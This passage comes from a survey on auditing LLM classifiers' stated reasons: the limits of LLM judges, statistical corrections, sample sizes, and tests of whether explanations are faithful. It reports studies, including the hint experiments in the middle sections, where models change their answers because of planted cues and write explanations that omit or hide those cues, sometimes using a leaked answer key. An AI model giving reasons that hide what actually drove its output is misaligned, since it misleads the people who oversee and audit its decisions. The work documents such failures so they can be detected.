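Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have an LLM judge compare the reasons. Many of the reported rates of flawed reasons depend on such a judge. Grading a reason is harder than grading a label because it requires understanding the source, the rule and the argument, and noticing what the argument leaves out. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) notes that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right may not be able to judge the steps that led to it.

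### Gaps that the judge fills in

Suppose a model gives this reason for removing the comment to Dana: "The way this comment addresses Dana breaks the forum's rules." This doesn't support the label, because it leaves out what is wrong with the comment. But a judge model that has also been given the comment may fill in the insult and grade the reason as if it had included it.

In one example from *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers removed an essential condition from the definition of a method for managing computer memory and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the result. The model stated the missing condition in its reasoning, describing memory pages as loading "only when they are referenced", and then accepted the definition without it.

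Something similar may have happened in *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small model to explain moderation decisions. An LLM judge found 86 percent of the explanations acceptable, but only 38 percent when the small model was not given the conversation it was explaining. The judge could still work out the intended label almost as well as before (F1 fell from 84 to 81), perhaps because it still had the conversation. Checking whether a reason points to the right label is therefore a poor test of the reason.

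Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, measured how well judges notice missing steps. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems, after people had approved every step, and deleted some of the middle steps. Three judges rated how complete the remaining solutions were, from 0 to 4. Even with 70 percent of the middle steps gone, the average rating was about 3. The researchers picked the deleted steps at random, so some may have been easy to do without.

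In a second test, they replaced one step with a plausible one that didn't follow from the steps before it. The judges saw either the solution up to and including that step or the whole solution. The table shows how often the judges reported an error.

| Judge | Bad step | Sound step | Solution with a bad step | Flawless solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
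| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The judges caught most of the errors, but when they read whole solutions they also rejected 40 to 55 percent of the flawless ones. They identified the exact faulty step in only 56 to 68 percent of the altered solutions. These judges are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

### Right answers with deliberately bad reasons

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models on correct answers with bad explanations. Each model wrote an answer and an explanation of a specified kind. It then received its own text in a new prompt and had to say, yes or no, whether the text was of that kind.

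| What the model had to write | How often it recognised this afterwards |
|---|---|
| Right answer, correct reason | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reason | 46% |

Random answers would be right half the time, so the models did no better than chance on incomplete reasons. On wrong reasons, the results ranged from 47 percent for GPT-5 to 100 percent for GPT-4o.

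Some of these failures may come from how the explanations were written, because the scoring did not check whether they had the intended flaw. The example in the instructions is itself doubtful. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete reason is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That reason rules out the other three numbers, so it is enough to choose 11. If the models wrote similar "incomplete" reasons, the judges were right to accept them.

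A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers, with a planted error in one answer of each pair, and asked them to choose the better answer and explain why. On a hard subset, the explanations for correct choices identified the planted error 44 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 92 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other judges in between. The published intervals are wide (11 to 78 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash) and are consistent with samples of only 4 to 13 explanations per judge, so the ranking is unreliable.

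The judges had trouble with omissions here too. On a set of pairs that the researchers built without using the judges' past mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 76.3 percent. But when the worse answer had left out an important qualification, Sonnet chose correctly only 36.7 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. There were just 30 such pairs. Llama-3.3-70B, which ranked fifth overall, did best on them, with 56.7 percent. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it notices omissions.

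### When people and the judge disagree about the flaw

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure one kind of mathematical mistake but ended up investigating the model used to judge the answers. Twelve models attempted school-level word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable answers. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the correct number and the model's working. It decided whether the answer was right and checked for several types of failure. The main one was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it, for example by calculating a quantity and leaving it out of the final sum.

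Native speakers of all eleven languages graded 179 of the answers. Cohen's kappa between them and the judge was 0.932 on whether the answer was right. That was the easy question, because everyone had the correct number to compare with. On whether a wrong answer showed collapse, kappa was 0.093, which is close to chance. These are the counts for the 142 answers that the speakers considered wrong:

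| | Speaker: collapse | Speaker: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: collapse** | 38 | 56 |
| **Judge: no collapse** | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, or 50.7 percent, when chance alone would give 45.7 percent.

To check whether the category was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language grade the same 142 answers without seeing the first speaker's verdicts. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, kappa was 0.659 between the two groups of speakers, but no higher than 0.094 between either group and the judge. People could apply the category fairly consistently, but the judge was applying it differently.

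The judge's instructions turned out to differ from the speakers' in four ways:

- They counted parts of the problem that the model had invented, as well as parts it had noticed.
- They asked for evidence of every type of failure in every answer, which may have encouraged the judge to find some. The speakers answered one yes/no question.
- They contained no worked example.
- They told the judge to grade against the reference answer.

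Beesetty then gave the same model the speakers' instructions word for word. On the 106 answers where both groups and the new judge gave a definite verdict, kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the instructions, although the experiment can't show which of the four differences mattered. The speakers' shared example may also have raised their agreement with each other, if it led them all to read the category narrowly.

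A second model would not have exposed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original instructions, agreed more with the judge (0.333) than with either group of speakers (0.064 and 0.090).

The study covers only wrong answers to mathematics problems built on eight patterns. Explaining why an answer is wrong is a different task from deciding whether a reason supports a correct label, so we can't apply these kappas to audits of classifiers. But a team auditing a classifier can make the same mistake in its instructions, and can find it the same way, by having two people grade a sample independently and comparing the judge's grades with both of theirs.

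### One answer, two flaws

Beesetty's categories also overlapped. The judge found evidence of more than one type of failure in half of the wrong answers (775 of 1,546), nearly always collapse and "reasoning drift", in which a solution starts correctly but a later error carries through to the end. A model that drops a condition halfway through a solution fits both descriptions.

The program that counted the failures tested the categories in a fixed order and assigned each wrong answer to the first one with any evidence. Of every 100 wrong answers, about 26 counted as collapse and about 15 as drift regardless of the order, about 9 fitted no specific category, and the other 50 went to whichever matching category came first. Collapse accounted for 76.4 percent of failures when the program tested it first and 26.4 percent when it came last. Testing drift before collapse changed the most common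 failure in eleven of the twelve models, although the judge's evidence was the same.

Flawed reasons for labels can overlap in the same way. "It threatens Dana and says 'damn'" contains a false claim and an irrelevant one. If an auditor must file it under either "not grounded" or "not supporting", the totals will depend on which the auditor checks first. Reporting how many reasons show each flaw is safer, even though the percentages may add up to more than 100. Beesetty counted collapse this way, regardless of the order of tests, and found evidence of it in 50.0 to 90.2 percent of failures, depending on the model.

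### Judges that make the same mistakes

If the judge makes the same error as the model it is grading, it will accept a reason based on that error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect when a model graded other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It also underestimated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

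Adding judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items with known labels. On 51 items all nine were wrong, when independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

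where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation.

It is unclear whether using judges from different providers solves this. In *Correlated Errors*, judges were especially generous to models from their own provider. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. Both studies, like the one with nine judges, tested verdicts on answers or labels, so errors could be more or less correlated when judges grade reasons.

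### Where judges do better

Model judges do worst on broad or ambiguous questions. In the study of medical quotations, the judge only had to decide whether a quotation supported a claim, and it agreed with two people about as well as they agreed with each other. Liu, Li and colleagues found that people and the judge agreed on whether the moderation explanations were acceptable in 94.8 percent of 386 cases. If both accepted about 87 percent of the explanations, they would agree 77 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.77.

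*RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions under written rules, shows that human reviewers agreed with automatic grading less often as the grading question got harder. They agreed with the grade for every final decision they checked. Agreement was 87.1 percent on whether the model had judged the rule's individual conditions correctly, and 81.5 percent on whether it had combined them correctly.

Ai and colleagues compared flawed reasoning across four kinds of task and found that their judge and human graders disagreed mostly about borderline cases, such as a sensible approach with an important step missing. In at least one disagreement, though, Claude was clearly wrong to accept the reasoning, which put a value of 18.13 in a range starting at 18.5.

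### What a reference rationale adds

A judge has less to work out if it can compare the reason with an expert's. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, had ten medical experts write out step-by-step reasoning for 500 difficult questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, considered each expert step separately and decided whether a model's rationale supported it. The rationale's score was the share of expert steps it supported.

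The researchers also had the judge grade without the experts' steps, so it had to estimate how many steps each question needed and how many of them the rationale contained. The table compares the judge's grades, with and without the experts' steps, to human experts' grades for twelve models.

| | Human experts | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' average scores | 0.45–0.76 | 0.48–0.77 | 0.82–0.91 |
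| Correlation with the experts' scores | – | 0.68–0.87 | 0.01–0.27 |
| Agreement with the experts' ranking of models (Kendall's tau, maximum 1) | – | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Without the reference, the judge gave every model a high score, and its scores barely separated good reasoning from bad. With the reference, its decisions about which steps to credit had an average F1 of 0.843 against the experts' decisions. The experts had not credited about 15 percent of the steps the judge credited, and the judge missed about 16 percent of the steps the experts had credited.

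The reference may have had a built-in advantage. According to one passage of the paper, the human graders decided for themselves which steps a question needed, but according to another, they looked for the steps already in the reference. If the second is right, the graders and the judge worked from the same list, which would make them more likely to agree. Like rationale consistency, the score doesn't penalise false claims that a model adds.

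Grading took the judge 52 minutes and the experts about 62 hours, not counting the time spent writing the reference reasoning.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers. Judges that rely only on references have the same gaps as those references. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all share the same gaps.

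A wrong reference can be worse. One of Beesetty's problems is to find what percentage of some puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", and the answer is 89 percent. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", which changed the correct answer to 11 percent. Every model's answer in those languages counted as wrong, although most of the models had solved the translated problem correctly. The judge found collapse in 27 of the 32 answers sampled, while the first group of native speakers found it in 4 and the second in 8. Beesetty discovered the translation error only by reading the items on which the judge and the speakers disagreed most.

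### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If we know how often a judge is wrong, we can correct the rate of flawed reasons it reports. Let *π* be the true share of flawed reasons. The judge flags a share *c* of the flawed reasons (its sensitivity) and clears a share *d* of the sound ones (its specificity). The share it flags overall, *f*, is made up of flaws it catches and sound reasons it wrongly flags:

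f = cπ + (1 − d)(1 − π)

Solving for *π* gives

π = (f + d − 1) / (c + d − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judges' scores.

Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of flawed reasons and clears 90 percent of sound ones. If it flags 30 percent of all reasons, the corrected rate of flawed reasons is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 29 percent. We can check this with 700 reasons, of which 200 are flawed. The judge catches 160 of the flawed reasons and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 sound ones, so it flags 210 in total, or 30 percent. The corrected and uncorrected rates are close only because the 40 flawed reasons it missed nearly cancel the 50 false alarms.

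If the same judge flags 15 percent, the corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.70, or about 7 percent, and more than half the flags are false alarms. If it flags less than 10 percent, the formula gives a negative rate, which means the sample was unrepresentative or the assumed error rates were wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, *c* + *d* − 1, is small, which happens when the judge is barely better than chance. If we treat the first group of native speakers as correct, Beesetty's original judge flagged 38 of 52 cases of collapse (73 percent) and cleared 34 of the other 90 (38 percent). The denominator is then only 0.11, so a one-point change in the share flagged would move the corrected rate by about nine points.

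A judge that flags nothing is worse still, because the reasons may have no flaws or the judge may be unable to detect them. If it never flags anything, *c* is 0 and *d* is 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested judges of automated transaction agents, concludes that a reported error rate of 0 percent puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some of the cases.

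The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on everything else as on the sample used to test it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. They list the assumption of constant accuracy as a limitation.

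A judge's accuracy can change a lot with the source of the text it grades. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, a GPT-5.4-mini judge passed a formal test for replacing a human reviewer on answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by models. *Correlated Errors* recommends checking a judge separately for each model it grades. The check should also use naturally occurring flaws, not only planted ones.

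### How many reasons to check

Even a perfect grader gives an uncertain rate if it grades only a sample. If 50 of 200 correct labels have flawed reasons, the estimate is 25 percent. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share found and *n* is the sample size. Here it gives roughly 19 to 31 percent. With 50 correct labels the interval would be 13 to 37 percent, and with 800 it would be 22 to 28. Halving the margin takes four times as many reasons. If the classifier is right 80 percent of the time, a team needs about 250 items to get 200 correct labels.

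The formula assumes that the reasons are independent. Twenty reasons about comments from one heated argument may all contain the same mistake, in which case they provide less information than twenty reasons about comments from different threads.

Measuring the judge's error rates on a small sample adds uncertainty to the corrected estimate. Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen reasons to measure *c* and *d*, and the judge then grades another 2,000. With the rates used above, if the judge flags 30 percent, the corrected estimate is 29 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of about 6 points, so adding the judge's 2,000 grades makes the estimate slightly less precise.

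A better method starts from the rate people found in their sample and adds part of the difference between the judge's flag rate on the 2,000 reasons and its flag rate on the 200. *Bias and Uncertainty* describes a version called PPI++, which would reduce the margin to about 5 points in this example.

People need to grade some of the reasons that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged. Behnam and colleagues did this for the messages to an AI companion and found no flaws in 50 reasons that their judge had passed. But even if 6 percent of the passed reasons were flawed, a sample of 50 would include no flawed reasons about one time in twenty. Flaws at that rate would raise the estimated share of flawed reasons in their dataset from 22 to about 26 percent.

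## Does the stated reason show what produced the label?

Grading shows whether a reason is a good one for the label, but not whether the model used it. A model that removes every comment containing a swear word could remove the comment to Dana because of "damn" and still give the best reason from the first section, that the comment calls her thick. The fault would become apparent only when the model removed a harmless comment, such as one in which somebody swore at a seized bolt.

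The order in which a model writes the label and the reason gives a partial clue. Most language models write from left to right, so each word can depend only on the words before it. If the label comes first, the reason can't have influenced it, although the reason may still correctly describe what did. If the reason comes first, it can influence the label, but the model may already have computed the label internally and generated a reason to match. Researchers found in 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

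### Hints that change the answer

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and asked for step-by-step reasoning before each answer. They also added a cue to the prompt. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was A, and in another, the user suggested an answer. Cues towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote arguments for those wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

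Turpin and colleagues' second experiment used 2,592 questions about social stereotypes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes each question as involving two people or groups who differ in one attribute, such as race or age, and asking something the text never states. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about both people, then swapped it between them. A model that relied on the evidence would have changed its answer after the swap. The models often chose the person who fitted the stereotype both times, citing whichever evidence supported that choice without mentioning the stereotype.

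Newer "reasoning" models write out a long train of thought before a short final answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two of these models questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, an LLM judge checked whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

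| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and were largely unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, nearly twice its earlier score, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient.

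The lowest rate in the table may be too low. Young attributed every switch to the hinted answer to the hint, but a model whose answer was unstable might have switched without it. Moving the hinted option to the top of the list, the weakest cue in the study, produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were accidental, the models acknowledged the hint in about 50 percent of the switches it caused.

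The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on the grading method. Acknowledgment of the professor's hint was 53.9 percent under one method and 97.3 percent under a second, which accepted certain key phrases as proof. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then picks B has mentioned the hint without saying that it influenced the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a stricter rule, which required the response to make clear that the cue led to the answer.

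An audit of short justifications could miss even the hints that models acknowledge in their trains of thought, because the justification given with a label usually resembles the final answer more than the train of thought. By a rough keyword count, Young found hints mentioned in about 87.5 percent of the trains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though final answers may leave it out simply because they are short.

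Hints towards right answers may be even harder to detect. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

If a hint changed the answer and the stated reason omits it, the reason is incomplete. But a model that acknowledges every planted hint may still leave out other influences. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that better models will stop being swayed by such hints, so the test will eventually have nothing to measure.

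### Deleting the quotation, or keeping nothing else

If a model quotes its evidence, an auditor can test the quotation without planting anything. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures, both based on the probability *p* that the model gives to its original label:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the quotation)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(quotation alone)

High comprehensiveness means the label depends on the quotation. Low sufficiency, despite the name, means the quotation is enough to produce the label.

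Suppose a model reads the review "The jacket is not waterproof, and the zip broke" and labels it "negative" with a probability of 0.95. The table gives invented results for two possible quotations.

| Quotation | p without it | p with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| "the zip broke" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Not" scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it turns a complaint into praise, while "The zip broke" scores better on sufficiency, because it is a complaint by itself. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures and a third can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that neither order is the true one, because a quotation can mean "the label depends on these words" or "these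 words are enough", and each measure tests one of those claims.

Low comprehensiveness therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the quotation. The broken zip may have fully contributed to the label, even if the leaking fabric was enough to support the same label once the zip was deleted. High comprehensiveness doesn't prove that the model relied on the quotation either, because deleting words can leave a text unlike the model's training data, and that alone may lower the label's probability. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises the same concern about keeping only the quotation.

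DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of ranking the words in film reviews by importance. They deleted growing shares of the top-ranked words and averaged the drop in the label's probability. Random rankings, the baseline, gave a drop of 0.058. Rankings by attention, the weights the model uses to combine words, gave 0.129. LIME, a method that repeatedly alters the text and records how the output changes, gave 0.187. Deleting the words ranked highest by attention therefore affected the label less, but attention matched the words that people had highlighted much better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, with 0.259 for random rankings). LIME had an advantage in the deletion test, since it chooses words by much the same procedure.

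Sufficiency scores can also be high because the choice of passage reveals the label. When Elbakian and Carton showed GPT-4 only the passages that annotators had marked in Wikipedia comments, it labelled 91.7 percent of the comments correctly, compared with 81.3 percent when it also saw the whole comment. The annotators had marked nothing in harmless comments, so the model probably took a blank passage to mean that there was no attack.

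*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that neither formula can be applied to a reason written in free prose, because the reason doesn't identify any words to delete. An auditor can also ask for quotations, but then the test covers only the quotations.

### Changing what the reason leaves out

An auditor can test whether "damn" influenced the label by removing the word from Dana's comment and running the model again. Wang and Song similarly swapped names to expose memory shortcuts.

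The auditor has to think of the cue first, or have a program suggest some. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that output a label without a reason. The models had learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence.
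2. A program kept the patterns that were statistically associated with a label.
3. GPT-4o rewrote sentences to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and another model checked the rewrites.
4. A pattern counted as a confirmed shortcut if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant.

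Nine of the ten patterns passed the test for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa. The only pattern that failed for both models paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. This pairing raised the odds of "contradiction" tenfold in the training data, but removing it had no reliable effect on either model. A strong cue in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a model relies on it, but doesn't show that it does.

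Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 words associated with positive or negative reviews and confirmed none of them. They consider this the right result because such words are legitimate evidence of sentiment. But the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so an editor could replace "excellent" with "superb", and a good classifier should then give the same label. The result suggests that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but it could still have used sentiment words in general.

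It is difficult to remove one pattern from a text without changing anything else. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 still had the right label. Rewrites often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate what any one pattern contributed. The model that wrote the altered stereotype questions in *A Removal Based Approach* made a simpler mistake. It kept confusing the two people until the researchers renamed them Person 1 and Person 2.

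The model under test can also propose the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models label a text, make a small edit that should reverse their own label, and then label the edited version. The share of successful reversals rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models first had to name the key evidence, their edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked, but generally reversed the label less often.

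A successful reversal is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" will reverse almost any competent classifier's label, so larger models may just be better at writing a clear opposite. A failed reversal is more informative, because it shows the model was wrong about what would change its own label.

### Corrupting the reason

Another approach is to change the reason and keep the source the same. If a model is given a faulty justification and its label changes to match the fault, the label depends on the justification. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect varied widely by task.

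*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, rather than left to right, so researchers can see when it settles on each word. LLaDA received real-world claims with evidence and had to return "true" or "false" and a short justification. It settled on the verdict within the first few steps, when most of the justification was still blank, whichever part the prompt requested first. The finished output might still read as if the justification led to the verdict.

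Devasier then prevented the model from filling in the verdict until it had written part of the justification. Waiting until 25 percent of the justification was written made no difference, but waiting until 90 percent was written lowered accuracy from 86.2 to 71.9 percent. The model often favoured the right verdict early on and changed it as the justification grew.

Two further experiments tested the link between verdict and justification in each direction. When Devasier set the wrong verdict in advance and let LLaDA fill in the justification, an LLM judge found that 44 percent of the justifications contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. Most of the other 56 percent supported the wrong verdict with bad logic or invented facts. Devasier then kept these justifications, masked words such as "true" and "supported", and let the model fill in only the verdict. It was right 57.3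 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent when given justifications written by people.

The 57.3 percent is hard to interpret. The test seems to have included the justifications that supported the right answer, so a model that followed every justification would have scored about 44 percent. LLaDA was right on 17.2 percent of the true claims and 73.4 percent of the false ones, which implies that about 71 percent of the claims were false. Answering "false" every time would therefore have scored about 71 percent, roughly the same as the score under the longest delay. Some of the decline may reflect a growing tendency to answer "false" rather than the influence of the argument.

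The experiments still show that the same model can write a justification after choosing a label and also change the label when given a different justification. The second result shows that a justification can affect the label, but it doesn't prove that this happens in normal use. If the label stays the same when the justification is corrupted, that doesn't prove the original justification had no effect, because the model may have detected the error and used the source text instead. Devasier tested one small model on justifications of about 48 tokens (words or parts of words), so the results may not carry over to models that write from left to right.

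### Predicting answers to similar cases

If an explanation describes how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at guessing the model's other decisions. Mayne and colleagues built a test on this idea. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict what it will answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

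gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

where *a₀* is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *a₁* the accuracy with it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 percent.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 percent (about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy). Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain information specific to that model, not just a sensible argument for the answer.

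But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

That case resembles Turpin and colleagues' stereotype questions, but most failures do not. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to explain how they used the important details, rather than hiding a bias.

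An explanation can also predict well without being the true one. On a forum where nearly everyone who insults people also swears, "I remove insults" predicts almost the same labels as "I remove swearing". The predictions differ only for posts that insult without swearing or swear without insulting. Mayne and colleagues took their cases from real data to keep them plausible, so such posts may seldom have appeared.

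### Word weights from a different model

In *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 label texts from four collections and give reasons. Patil also trained a separate, simpler classifier, a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight for or against each label. For each text, Patil counted how many of the five words that most influenced this classifier appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reason.

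On short descriptions of companies, albums and the like, reasons for correct labels contained 52 percent of the words that supported the label, while reasons for wrong labels contained 30 percent. That gap was 6 percentage points for news articles, 3 for film reviews and less than 2 for emotions. Patil reports that reasons for wrong labels contained more of the words that counted *against* the label. On the emotion texts, though, they contained slightly fewer.

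The method measures how much DeepSeek-R1 and the logistic regression have in common. It can't show what produced DeepSeek-R1's labels, because the weights belong to the logistic regression. A faithful reason would score badly if DeepSeek-R1 used evidence that the logistic regression couldn't represent, such as sarcasm, while an unfaithful reason would score well if it repeated the obvious words. To test faithfulness, Patil would have to delete those words and run DeepSeek-R1 again.

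### Does an audit need faithful reasons?

The argument that faithfulness is essential is strongest where the law requires the actual reasons for a decision. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons. Under the official interpretation, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". One purpose of this rule is to discourage discrimination. Without it, a lender who turned someone down because of race could cite a short credit history, which might be true and might even be enough to justify a refusal, so checking it against the application would reveal nothing wrong.

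Faithfulness can be hard to define even with full access to the scoring formula. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. Ranking factors by how much the score would fall if each were corrected would instead name the short history and the heavy credit use, since correcting either one lowers the score by 4. Both methods describe the formula accurately, but the applicant's chance of finding an error in the file depends on which one the lender uses.

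Elbakian and Carton write that, by a strict definition, an explanation a model produces on request is inherently unfaithful, because it is only more text generated alongside the label. But they argue that a person checking a decision mainly needs to know whether the label is right, and a correct quotation can help with that whatever produced the label. They call this *external* faithfulness, as opposed to *internal* faithfulness, which concerns the model's workings.

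This is persuasive for a single decision. The comment did insult Dana, the forum bans insults, and its author has no good ground for appeal even if the word "damn" produced the label. People often decide by instinct and find the proper justification afterwards, and we usually judge the decision by that justification.

The argument is weaker for a series of decisions. Suppose the swear-word model reviews 100 insulting comments, 60 of which contain swearing. It removes those 60, giving a true and sufficient reason each time, and keeps the 40 polite insults. Every removal passes the audit, but the forum's rules treat both kinds of insult alike, and the model enforces them only against people who swear. If those people mostly come from one region or age group, the model treats that group more harshly.

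An auditor could discover this without faithful reasons by checking a sample of kept comments, or by adding and removing swear words and comparing the labels. The auditor needs to know what the labels depend on, and testing them directly is often a surer way to find out than trusting the model's stated reasons. The lender's case is different because the law gives each applicant a right to the actual reasons. A test of the lender's decisions as a whole might rule out discrimination, but it wouldn't show a rejected applicant which entry in the file to correct.

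## Do stated reasons help people catch wrong labels?

Teams that show moderators a model's reasons along with its labels usually assume that people can spot a mistake more easily in a reason than in a bare label. Elbakian and Carton call this the implicit assumption behind using explanations to check a model's decisions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* expresses the hope that explanations will make moderators faster, more accurate and more consistent.

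Suppose a member of the motorcycle forum swears at a seized bolt, and a model labels the comment "remove", giving as its reason that the comment insults another member. A moderator now knows what to check for, and will find no insult and keep the comment if they read it. But if they read only the reason, they may believe it, and the explanation will have made the mistake harder to catch. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called *over-reliance*.

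### A measure that blind acceptance can't raise

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called *balanced verifiability*. It sorts a model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without seeing the reason. Raters then judge the answers with the reasons, and the measure is their average accuracy across the four groups:

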